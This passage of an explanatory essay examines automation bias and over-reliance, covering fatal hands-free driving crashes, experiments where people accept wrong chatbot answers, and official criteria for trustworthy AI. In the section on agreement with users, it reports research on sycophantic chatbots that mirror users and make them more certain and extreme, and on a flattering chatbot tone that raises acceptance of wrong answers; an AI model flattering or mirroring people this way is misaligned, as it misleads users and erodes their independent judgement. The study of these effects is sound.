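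These figures can't be compared directly with the pathologists' 7%, which is a share of all cases, including those where the AI was right. The pathologists had also committed to an answer before they saw any advice, while the radiologists hadn't, which is closer to how people usually use such tools. The ten correct suggestions at the start are a short version of the long runs that Parasuraman and Manzey describe.

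*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, describes similar results with chest X-rays, where clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable. It also says nobody has run a comparable experiment on live ultrasound scanning.

### A stationary car in San Antonio

Outside experiments, people can die when a driver stops checking, as they did in two 2024 crashes that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. Both involved Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver's hands are off the wheel. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* explains that with such systems the driver remains responsible for watching the road and detecting hazards.

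In San Antonio, Texas, a Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped on the highway. According to the NTSB, another driver had changed lanes to avoid the Honda and then saw the crash in her rearview mirror. CNN (2026) reported that in both crashes, neither the Mach-E's driver nor its automation braked or tried to steer away. The NTSB found that the San Antonio driver failed to respond because of distraction, "likely from the in-vehicle navigation system, stemming from overreliance" on the automation (quoted in Collision Repair Mag). It also found that Ford's driver-monitoring system did not do enough to keep drivers' eyes on the road.

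The NTSB uses "overreliance" more broadly than the experiments that count how often people follow wrong advice. In the San Antonio crash, neither BlueCruise nor the driver reacted to the stopped car. BlueCruise had given no wrong advice, so this was an error of omission. The second crash, in Philadelphia, is a less clear example, because the NTSB attributed it not only to overreliance but also to alcohol, probable phone use and driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone.

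An accident report can establish what happened in one crash, but not how often drivers stop watching the road, because investigators don't examine the trips that distracted drivers finish safely. It also can't show what the same driver would have done without the automation, since drivers in ordinary cars look at their navigation screens too.

### Whether this is a bias at all

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. Checking takes time and attention that people could spend on other things, so even someone who checks as often as they should will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove that a person checked too little. To show complacency, researchers must first work out how often the person should check, then show that they checked less often.

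A simple sum illustrates this. Suppose an aid errs in 1% of cases, and a check takes one minute and catches 80% of errors. The time that a check saves on average is:

Expected saving = error rate × share of errors caught × cost of a missed error

If a missed error takes 60 minutes to fix, a check saves 0.01 × 0.8 × 60 = 0.48 minutes on average, so it isn't worth the minute it takes. If the error takes 500 minutes to fix, the check saves four minutes on average and is worth doing.

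| Aid's error rate | Cost of a missed error | Expected saving per check | Worth one minute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 minutes | 0.48 minutes | No |
| 1% | 125 minutes | 1 minute | Break-even |
| 1% | 500 minutes | 4 minutes | Yes |
| 0.1% | 500 minutes | 0.4 minutes | No |

In the last row, the aid has become ten times as reliable, so a person who used to check every case should now stop checking. An observer who saw only her behaviour might mistake the change for learned carelessness.

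Bainbridge's problem can also reinforce itself, as the sum shows. If lack of practice reduces the share of errors a person catches from 80% to 10%, a check in the third row saves only half a minute and is no longer worth her time, even though the errors are as serious as before. She isn't complacent by this standard for skipping it, but whoever let her skills decline may have made a mistake.

People can usually check some cases and skip others. Suppose half of the aid's errors occur in a recognisable tenth of cases, such as blurred photographs. The error rate is then 5% for blurred photographs and about 0.56% for the others. If a missed error wastes 60 minutes, checking a blurred photograph saves 2.4 minutes on average and is worth doing, while checking a clear one saves about 0.27 minutes and isn't.

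*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the standard that Moray asked for. It calculates how people should divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and assigns a penalty for departing from that. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently. But they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency. The best strategy in this model was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas the error rate matters a great deal in the calculation above. Whether someone counts as complacent can therefore depend on the researcher's model of good checking.

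Moray's objection especially weakens the evidence from Rosbach and colleagues. They treat the experts' shift towards the AI's estimates as anchoring, a bias in which people give too much weight to a number they have seen. But the experts moved about halfway on average, and Rosbach and colleagues also cite the view that moving halfway towards independent advice is generally rational. The average shift is therefore not evidence of bias. Moving just as far when the AI was visibly wrong would have been better evidence, but the experts moved less in those cases.

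The missed checks in the simulated flights are harder to explain as a sensible choice. The students had little to lose from missing a gauge, but they don't seem to have gained anything by neglecting the gauges. Saving their attention for the joystick should have improved their tracking, yet they tracked no better than the students without the aid, and they didn't report making less effort. The pilots who shut down an engine because of a single message failed by their own standard, which they wrote down afterwards.

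"Bias" therefore seems a fair word for some of this behaviour. But a high rate of missed failures doesn't show bias unless we also know how much effort checking would have taken and what losses it would have prevented.

### When following wrong advice is a fault

A person who follows wrong advice has made a mistake, but she isn't always to blame for it. She is at fault if she skipped a check that was worth making, given what she knew or could easily have found out, or if she ignored good evidence against the advice. She was unlucky if checking would have taken more effort than the expected harm justified, or if she checked properly and the error was one that checks don't catch.

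With the figures above, someone who spends 500 minutes checking all 1,000 cases will still miss two of the aid's ten errors through bad luck. If she checks none, she will miss all ten, including eight she should have caught. Her neglect does no harm in the 990 cases where the aid is right, but she is just as careless in those.

By this test, the San Antonio driver was at fault. Glancing at the road takes almost no effort, and failing to see a stopped car can kill someone. Whether the doctor is at fault for not opening a clear, unflagged photograph depends on how many melanomas the system misses. Minutes are a crude measure of the harm from a missed melanoma, but that harm is so much worse than a minute's work that even a low error rate would justify a look.

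The maker may not have published the error rate, so she can't work out how much checking is enough. The clinic may also give her only ten seconds a photograph, so she can't check even if she knows she should. In that case, the clinic is at fault for setting the pace.

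## People who accept wrong answers from chatbots

The students in the simulated cockpit could check their aid against gauges that were always right. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together has nothing like that to check the answer against. A wrong answer looks much like a right one, and she doesn't already know the answer.

Chatbots also handle a far wider range of tasks than older automation such as an autopilot. They answer questions on almost any subject, so a user who knows that a chatbot gives good recipes has learned little about how well it handles tax law. Chatbots sometimes produce plausible but false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that these answers can be just as fluent and confident as correct ones.

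Users cannot check everything a chatbot tells them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking tasks contain a claim worth checking. Even professionals who could check sometimes don't. Courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents with AI-invented citations.

### Film questions chosen to fool an AI

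Over-reliance on chatbots is hard to study because following a chatbot is sensible if it is usually right. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, avoided this problem by choosing questions that their AI nearly always answered wrongly. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Such details seldom appear in the text used to train language models. Participants could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know".

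In the first experiment, some participants could ask a language model called Step 3.5 Flash each question, and the others had no AI. People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people with it. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with replies recorded earlier. This time, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people with it.

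The other three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. Participants in the money groups gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's reply appeared automatically beside every question.

| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
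| 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the three groups without money, the share of right answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. Some participants must therefore have given up answers they would have got right alone.

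Only experiment 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without money, average confidence was 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it, about 2.6 times as high. With money, it was 37.7 and 73.5, about 1.9 times as high. Marcoccia and colleagues write in their abstract that confidence "nearly doubled", which fits only the groups with money. The fall in accuracy they report in the same sentence comes from the groups without money. Press coverage repeated the mismatch, as in Constantin's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026). Constantin also pairs the fall in declined questions from 44% to 3% with the fall in accuracy, though these come from different experiments.

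Having money at stake helped somewhat. Participants who did asked the AI less often (4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44 in experiment 2, and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in experiment 3), and more of their answers were right. In experiments 3 and 4, they also declined to answer more often, but still far less often than people without AI. None of the three experiments supported the preregistered prediction that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on declining.

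Under these payment rules, answering is worthwhile only for participants who think they are more likely to be right than wrong. At the rates in experiment 3, a participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, while one without AI would have lost about 3 cents.

### Whether the participants were unreasonable

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain the fall in "I don't know" answers, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and presumably judged the AI by their experience of chatbots in general. Someone who believes that chatbots answer four out of five film questions correctly should answer with the AI's help, even when money is at stake. Some participants may therefore have made a reasonable but very inaccurate estimate of the AI's reliability.

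The participants failed to distinguish between kinds of question. A user who knows that language models learn mostly from text might suspect that they answer questions about the colour of a costume less reliably than questions about the plot, but that is a lot to expect of someone paid 30 pence for a short survey.

Not all the recorded replies were wrong. One of the 18 described the turtle in the animated film *Momo* as green, which the researchers' marking scheme accepts. Another described the football shirts as white with blue trim, and the scheme accepts "white". Someone who copied every reply would therefore have scored about 6% on average, or 11% with credit for the shirts. In experiment 4, participants without money scored 7%, about what they would have got by copying. Those with money scored 14%, so at least some of them must have used their own knowledge. This supports Marcoccia and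 colleagues' conclusion that AI advice affects people's willingness to judge for themselves more than their ability.

The experiments can't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions to produce errors. When they tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the question about which vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway* wrong, but they were often right on the others. The experiments also don't show whether "I don't know" answers would drop as much if the AI were usually right, in which case the drop might do little harm.

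Shaw and Nave (2026) coined the term "cognitive surrender" for a similar pattern. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether the AI was accurate. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure eliminated the effect. This variation makes the experiments less open to the objection about hand-picked questions. But Shaw and Nave scored answers only as right or wrong, so their results can't show whether the AI made people less willing to admit ignorance.

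### When a web search is one click away

People at home can look things up, but the film experiments didn't record whether participants did. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. An embedded chatbot showed each participant three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could use a web search button below the chatbot or any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

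Some people still accepted wrong answers. Whether participants checked an answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some always checked and others never did. Yazan and colleagues count constant checking as a sign of under-reliance, but checking a right answer before accepting it only takes extra time.

The results may understate over-reliance. To remove careless participants, the researchers excluded anyone who had agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. This was a reasonable precaution, but it may also have removed the people who relied on the chatbot most.

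Participants who consulted a second AI source tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search did not. This doesn't prove that asking a second chatbot works better than searching the web. The researchers chose each wrong answer because it was the most common misleading one in search results, so a hurried search was likely to turn up the same mistake. People who think of asking a second chatbot may also know more about how chatbots fail.

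Yazan and colleagues describe earlier studies with mixed results. Kim and colleagues (2024) asked people medical questions. Those with access to AI checked less and were less accurate than those without it, although they were free to look elsewhere. Kaiser and colleagues (2025) had people choose the best of several options using either ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT users visited fewer websites but did no worse.

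### A warm tone

Yazan and colleagues also tested whether a friendly manner makes people more likely to accept an answer. Half of their participants were given a neutral chatbot, and the other half a warm one that gave the same answers with emojis and emotional language. The warm chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and closed by offering to explore the topic further. When the answer was wrong, people agreed with the warm chatbot more often than with the neutral one.

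The emojis contained no information about mirrors or dolphins, so any extra agreement they produced had nothing to do with how reliable the chatbot was. The experiment can't separate their effect from that of the praise or the offer of more help. Participants rated the neutral version 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm version 5.66, so the neutral chatbot was only slightly less warm. A colder one might have produced a larger difference.

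Other evidence on warmth is mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite a study by Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that warmth made chatbots seem less risky but did not make people more willing to accept them. Both results could hold, because a user may be no more willing to accept a friendly chatbot but still see less reason to check its answers.

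### A known organisation behind the chatbot

Researchers have hardly tested the seemingly obvious idea that people trust a chatbot more on an airline's or a hospital's website than on an unknown one. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research on chatbots that speak for an organisation and found few direct studies of how customers respond to the chatbots' errors. They suggest that a brand may make it harder for users to judge a chatbot's accuracy, but describe the question as understudied. Most of the studies they did find measured whether people relied on an answer, but not whether they had doubted or checked it first.

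An organisation's backing can also be a good reason to rely on its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal disagreed and held Air Canada responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. A passenger who relies on a wrong answer from an official chatbot may therefore have a claim against the company for her losses, although the company's backing doesn't make wrong answers less likely.

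### Agreement with what the user already thought

Users may also trust a chatbot too much when it agrees with them. Suppose a doctor looks at a photograph of a mole and estimates an 80% chance that it is melanoma, and an AI gives the same estimate from the same photograph. If the two had used different evidence, and melanoma was as likely as not to begin with, she could multiply the odds (4 to 1 and 4 to 1, making 16 to 1) and be 94% sure. But if the AI responded to the same irregular border that she noticed, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 80%.

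Correlation neglect means treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), by Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, cites experiments by Enke and Zimmermann in which people made this mistake when combining information from several sources. It also cites a study in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some conditions.

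The same researchers developed the idea further in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). In their model, a person who neglects the overlap completely decides by adding up the evidence:

Total = her own evidence + β × the AI's evidence

Here β stands for her trust in the AI. At 1 she gives its evidence full weight, and at 0 she ignores it.

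An AI can make a doctor's decision worse by repeating evidence she has already counted. Suppose the doctor has five clues of equal strength. Two are visible in the photograph and suggest melanoma, while the other three come from examining the patient and suggest a harmless mole. Her total is 2 − 3 = −1, so she correctly decides that the mole is harmless. The AI sees only the photograph, so its total is +2. If she gives that full weight (β = 1), her new total is −1 + 2 = +1 and she wrongly decides that it is melanoma. With β below 0.5, she would keep her correct answer.

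A certain amount of distrust can therefore protect people from double-counting. Kong and colleagues call the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has λ, and show that a weak AI can make a person who ignores the overlap less accurate when:

λ > 1 − β/2

For someone who gives the AI full weight, this means she already has more than half of the AI's evidence. If λ is 0.9, she is better off without the AI until it is about 80% as informative as she is. Up to a point, improving a weak AI makes her less accurate, because she counts more evidence twice.

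The losses are small, however. Under the model's formula, a person who is right 76% of the time alone, with full trust and an overlap of 0.9, never falls below about 75% accuracy. Double-counting can affect her confidence much more than her accuracy, as when the doctor's confidence jumped from 80% to 94%.

In the model, when a weak AI harms a person who neglects the overlap, the pair does worse than the person alone but still better than the AI alone. MIT overstates the danger in its press release, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (distributed by WebWire), where it warns that with strong neglect and high overlap, the team will do worse than either the person or the AI would alone.

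When Kong and colleagues applied the model to real data, the overlap was only 0.07 for one AI and 0.13 for another. Overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 0.20, and close to zero in moral reasoning. With the low trust they measured, a weak AI would do harm only if the overlap were above about 0.86. The results also ruled out complete correlation neglect. Correlation neglect is therefore a plausible explanation for some bad decisions, but it did little damage in the one dataset they tested.

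Chatbots may also agree with users because they tend to mirror what users say, which researchers call sycophancy. If a chatbot repeats what a user has said, its agreement gives her no new evidence. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which sycophantic AI made people more certain and more extreme in their attitudes without their realising it. In the same line of research, people who discussed a quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to apologise.

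### People who ignore good answers

Kong and colleagues used data from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They answered each question alone, then saw a reply from either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. In the 2,199 cases that Kong and colleagues analysed, accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, a large benefit that the film experiments could not have shown.

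But people who used GPT-4o, the stronger model, could have done even better. Their accuracy was 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. When GPT-4o's answer differed from a person's first answer, people chose GPT-4o's about 70% of the time. A statistical rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right chose GPT-4o's in 92% of these cases, and would have raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. People who used Llama scored 79.5% and Llama alone scored 78.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

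Kong and colleagues estimate that people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved (β = 0.285). They could still have followed the AI more than a quarter of the time, because strong evidence can determine a person's answer even when they give it too little weight.

The estimate may also exaggerate how unreasonable participants were. To calculate how much weight the AI deserved on each question, Kong and colleagues ran it up to 50 times and counted how often it was right. Participants saw only one reply and couldn't know this rate, so some of what the researchers call under-trust may be a lack of information. Participants could also read the reasoning in the reply, which the rule didn't use. That may be why the rule did 1.4 points worse than participants did with Llama.

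ChatBench seems to contradict the film experiments, in which people with AI hardly ever declined to answer and were mostly wrong. One likely reason is that ChatBench participants had already committed to an answer, while people in the film experiments could consult the AI first. Another is that the ChatBench participants probably knew more about the subject. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people usually move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, but that finding is about people who already have an opinion, which someone with no idea what Monica drives does not.

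People can also fail to benefit from a capable model when they use it for medical advice. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what to do about it. The participants identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and did no better than people who used their usual resources. They may have rejected good advice, which would be under-reliance, or they may have left out symptoms the models needed, which would not.

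### Personal questions without a right answer

The strict definition of over-reliance, following a system where it is wrong, is of little use when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave her partner, because nobody can mark the answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore look at how people involve AI in forming their judgements instead of at whether the result is correct. They say that people use a chatbot as an "oracle" when they ask it to settle a personal question for them, and contrast this with asking for help in thinking it through. The examples here are adapted from theirs:

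| Task | Using the chatbot as an oracle | Asking for help |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Is she upset with me? | What might her message mean? |
| Judging right and wrong | Was my manager unfair? | What would make the criticism fair or unfair? |
| Choosing what to do | What should I do tonight? | What are some options for tonight? |
| Writing | Write to her and say I can't come. | Make my draft shorter. |

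The researchers used a language model to classify about 69,000 prompts from two public collections. More than 90% of questions about the meaning of a situation or about right and wrong were of the oracle kind. For choosing and writing, the figure was roughly half.

They also asked 52 people to donate their chat histories, which contained about 141,000 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle questions rose steadily over that period. These people aren't typical, since the researchers recruited only regular users who took personal matters to a chatbot, and most of those who qualified never finished the study. The trends were weaker in the larger public collection. As a share of all prompts, only requests to interpret a situation showed a clear increase.

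Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the kind of question they asked chatbots most often. As a group, they ranked weighing up different perspectives as their second most common use, but it was second to last in the data. They ranked asking the chatbot to decide fourth, although it was the most common use in the data.

Warmth and agreement may also affect whether people accept wrong answers. In an experiment with 520 people, Cheng and colleagues found that those who felt warmer and more positive about AI used it more as an oracle. In a separate dataset from 1,015 people, chatbots that favoured a particular point of view led people to ask more questions that treated the chatbot as an oracle.

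People can ask a chatbot an oracle question without over-relying on it. A prompt shows what someone asked for, but not what she did with the reply. Cheng and colleagues themselves cite research in which people's feelings about the result of a coin flip revealed what they had wanted all along. Similarly, someone might ask a chatbot whether to quit her job, read "yes", and realise from her dismay that she wants to stay. She has still made up her own mind. And someone who asks for a message saying that she can't come has already made the main decision, which is not to go.

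It might be better to say that people over-rely on a chatbot when they hand over judgements they would, on reflection, want to make themselves. After seeing a report on their own chat histories, 23 of the 52 participants said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount, and four said less. One wrote that when stressed or facing big decisions, they tended to just ask AI to decide.

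This definition also has problems. Someone who is happy to let a chatbot run her life would never count as over-relying on it. People's reflections also depend on how researchers word the question. The report in this study described oracle use as "Tell me what to think or do", which few people would like to read about themselves.

Personal questions often include factual ones, to which the strict definition still applies. A chatbot that advises someone to quit her job may also tell her that she can claim unemployment benefit straight away. Whether she should quit depends partly on her values, but her eligibility for the benefit is a matter of fact. If she resigns because the chatbot gave her wrong information about the benefit, she has over-relied on the chatbot in the same sense as a pilot who shuts down a working engine.

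## Judging trustworthiness without asking what users feel

Popularity doesn't make a chatbot more reliable if it gets the rules on unemployment benefit wrong. Even if 92% of users trust it, someone about to resign from her job still wouldn't know whether she could claim. To judge whether the chatbot deserves trust, she needs criteria that don't depend on how its users feel.

### The opinion-change test

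A criterion measures users' attitude to a system if its result would change when every user's opinion of the system changed and nothing else did. If the result would stay the same, the criterion measures something else, which may be the system's trustworthiness. This test applies the argument that separates trust from trustworthiness to one criterion at a time.

A measure of an AI system's trustworthiness should not change when only its users' feelings change. Suppose the doctors who use a system to check photographs of moles all become enthusiastic about it. Its satisfaction score would rise the next day, but it would still miss the same share of melanomas, so only the miss rate passes this test.

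The test holds constant what the doctors do. In a real clinic, doctors who are enthusiastic about the system might stop checking the photographs, and more melanomas would go untreated. The test excludes this effect because it concerns how well the doctors and the system perform together. A criterion may also depend on opinions about something other than the system. A program that recommends films has to predict what people will like, so its accuracy depends on their taste in films, but not on what they think of the program.

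A criterion can be independent of users' opinions and still be useless. For example, the colour of the screen doesn't depend on what users think, but it has nothing to do with detecting melanomas.

### What the official lists require

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The system should be valid and reliable, which NIST considers necessary for trustworthiness. It should also be safe, protect privacy, treat people fairly, and withstand attacks and other shocks. People should be able to find out about the system and hold someone accountable for it. They should also be able to understand how it works and what its outputs mean. NIST adds that the seven characteristics rarely all matter in the same setting.

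The European Commission's expert group on AI set out seven requirements in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019): accountability, transparency, technical robustness and safety, human agency and oversight, fairness and non-discrimination, privacy and good handling of data, and the well-being of society and the environment. According to *Keep Trusting*, a paper on trust in AI systems, these guidelines inspired the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

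The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines trustworthiness much more briefly, as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Bisconti and colleagues used this definition as their starting point.

NIST is revising its framework. In a July 2025 plan, the White House instructed the institute to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). In April 2026, NIST released a concept note on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed on 30 September 2026, still links to the framework.

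Most items on these lists pass the opinion-change test, provided that someone measures them in the right way:

| Criterion | What an assessor could examine | Could a change of opinion alone change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | Errors on cases with known answers | No |
| Robustness | Errors on unfamiliar cases | No |
| Security and resilience | Results of attempted attacks | No |
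| Safety | Injuries and near misses under stated conditions | No |
| Privacy | Who can get hold of the data | No |
| Human oversight | Whether a person can overrule or stop the system | No |
| Accountability | Who has to answer for harm | No |
| Environmental well-being | Energy use | No |
| Fairness | Error rates for each group | Only if fairness means that users feel fairly treated |
| Transparency | What information users can get | Only if the assessor measures confidence instead |
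| Explainability | Whether users can predict what the system will do | Only if users merely rate the explanation |
| Meeting expectations | Depends on what "expectations" means | Yes, unless someone fixes the requirements first |
| Acceptable risk | Depends on who accepts the risk | Yes, if the users do |

Even measured accuracy can depend on how much people trust the AI. NIST uses the ISO definition of accuracy, which is closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true", and accepted values can be opinions. For example, a clinic that has no biopsy for most moles may use its doctors' diagnoses as the correct answers. If the doctors see the AI's output first, those who trust it will copy more of its mistakes, which will then be counted as correct. Suppose the AI is wrong about 15 moles in 100, and the doctors copy ten of those errors but are otherwise right. The AI will seem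 to be 95% accurate instead of 85%. The people who supply the reference answers should therefore not see the AI's output.

Ideas of fairness differ among cultures, as NIST observes, so people have to choose a standard of fairness. Whether a system meets that standard then doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If the standard is equal accuracy, a system that is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin falls short by 15 percentage points, even if every patient feels fairly treated.

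### Transparency and explanations

NIST defines transparency by how much information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whatever their opinion of the system. But NIST also writes that transparency "increases confidence in the AI system", which is a claim about attitudes and shouldn't be true of every system. If the maker of the melanoma system publishes its accuracy on dark skin, doctors with mostly dark-skinned patients should become less confident in it. A regulator who scored transparency by users' confidence would give the maker a reason to hide the figure. Duenser and Douglas cite evidence that transparency sometimes lowers trust, which is a good result when the system is poor.

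Explanations are harder to assess, because they work only if users understand them. But understanding a system is different from approving of it, and an experimenter can measure understanding separately. Suppose 40 doctors read that a system judges moles mainly by their borders, and then predict how it will classify new photographs. If 30 of them correctly predict that it will miss a melanoma with a smooth border, those 30 have understood something important about the system, though they may well think less of it as a result.

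Comparing the doctors' predictions with the system's output also checks whether the explanation is true. Duenser and Douglas found that papers rarely discussed the accuracy of explanations, and they warned that an explanation meant to foster trust could manipulate users' beliefs. A rating of how helpful the explanation seemed would not reveal such manipulation.

NIST argues for explainability on the assumption that people perceive risk because they can't make sense of a system's output. That is sometimes true, but people may also perceive a risk because it is real.

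### Whether meeting expectations is enough

To expect something can mean to predict it or to require it. A person may predict that a cheap chatbot will get a third of her tax questions wrong, but require her accountant to get them right. If trustworthiness meant doing what stakeholders predict, a bad chatbot could become trustworthy by making mistakes until people predicted them.

ISO's definition requires a system to meet expectations "in a verifiable way". By expectations it presumably means requirements, but these can also change with opinion if nobody writes them down, since users who have grown fond of a system may ask less of it. The word "verifiable" helps because an expectation has to be stated before anyone can verify it. NIST quotes a stricter ISO definition for validation, which calls for objective evidence that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. If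 a clinic writes down before the test that the system must catch 95% of melanomas on every skin tone, the result won't change if its doctors later feel differently about the system.

The ISO definition doesn't specify whose requirements count. A clinic may want fewer false alarms while its patients want fewer missed cancers, and one system may be unable to satisfy both.

### Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt on acceptable risk

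Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the EU chose to judge AI's trustworthiness by whether its risks are acceptable. They reviewed research on trust in institutions and on AI in the public sector, and concluded that the EU has a simplistic conception of trust and is overselling what its regulation can do. According to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023), the EU hopes that regulating AI's risks will increase trust and so get people to use more AI.

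In an earlier version of the paper, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022) doubted that the Act would succeed in engineering citizens' trust, and warned that people's trust may not match the trustworthiness of the systems in use. This is a real danger if trust is an attitude, because a law can make a system safer without its users noticing, and labelling a system's risks acceptable can reassure people even when the system suits them badly.

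Whether a system is trustworthy is also a different question from whether its risk is acceptable. Suppose there is no other test for a rare disease, and a new AI system detects it 60% of the time. Using the system may be an acceptable risk because the alternative is no test at all, but a patient shouldn't trust a negative result. A system that recognises faces almost perfectly may still pose an unacceptable risk if a government uses it to track its critics. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the benefits, the alternatives and what people use the system for, but none of these change how often the system is right.

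One reply is that a regulator needs a cut-off because it has to allow some systems and forbid others, and no cut-off can capture everything that trustworthiness involves. Another possible reply is that if the Act makes reliable evidence about systems available, it may help people decide which ones to trust, even though its own verdicts concern risk. This reply draws on *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (2024), a paper on AI in digital health, which describes the Act as an attempt to create an "epistemic environment of trust". The phrase suggests conditions in which people can know enough to trust well.

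These replies are better arguments for the rules than for the word "trustworthy". A regulator can reasonably decide that a system's risk is acceptable, but "permitted" would be a clearer description of that system.

Whether "acceptable risk" passes the opinion-change test depends on who accepts the risk. A limit that an authority sets in advance, such as one missed melanoma in 200, passes. A survey of whether users accept the risk fails, because a dangerous system could then count as trustworthy once users changed their minds about it. Uptake would also fail, because people sometimes adopt things they shouldn't. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* quotes the enacted Act as aiming to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The rate of uptake might show whether the Act has achieved its economic aim, but not whether the systems people adopted were good.

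### NIST's withdrawn draft on user trust

Stanton and Jensen (2021) pointed out in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft report for NIST, that a system can meet all its technical requirements without attracting many users. They proposed an equation for how much a person trusts a system, with two inputs. User trust potential is her general readiness to trust AI. Perceived system trustworthiness combines her experience of using the system with her view of its technical characteristics.

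*A Matter of Trust* (2021), an announcement from the American National Standards Institute, lists the draft's nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. In the draft's model, a user judges each characteristic by how much it seems to matter for the task and whether the system seems to have enough of it. The draft applies the model to diagnosing an illness and choosing music. A user might think 90% accuracy is plenty for choosing songs but far too low for a diagnosis.

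The result of this equation changes with users' opinions, as it should, because the equation is about trust. But Stanton and Jensen also write that trustworthiness "is perceived by the trustor, rather than a direct reflection of trustee characteristics". Taken literally, this would mean nobody could be mistaken about a system's trustworthiness, because it would be whatever each user perceived. Stanton and Jensen probably don't mean it literally, since elsewhere they distinguish a system's technical trustworthiness from the user's trust.

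NIST withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023 without giving a reason in the notice, and released its framework three weeks later. None of the framework's seven characteristics requires users to view the system favourably.

### Four measurements for a chatbot

A chatbot's trustworthiness is harder to measure than a melanoma classifier's because people use chatbots for so many tasks. An assessor could start with four measurements that don't involve asking users for their opinion.

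The simplest measure is the error rate for each task. NIST recommends test sets that represent the expected conditions of use, and notes that accuracy measurements may include separate results for different parts of the data. For a chatbot, separate results are essential. Suppose a tester asks 900 questions about cooking, of which the chatbot gets 95% right, and 100 about tax, of which it gets 60% right. Its overall score is 91.5%, which would mislead someone who asks only about tax. The tax score is also uncertain, because with only 100 questions its 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 69%.

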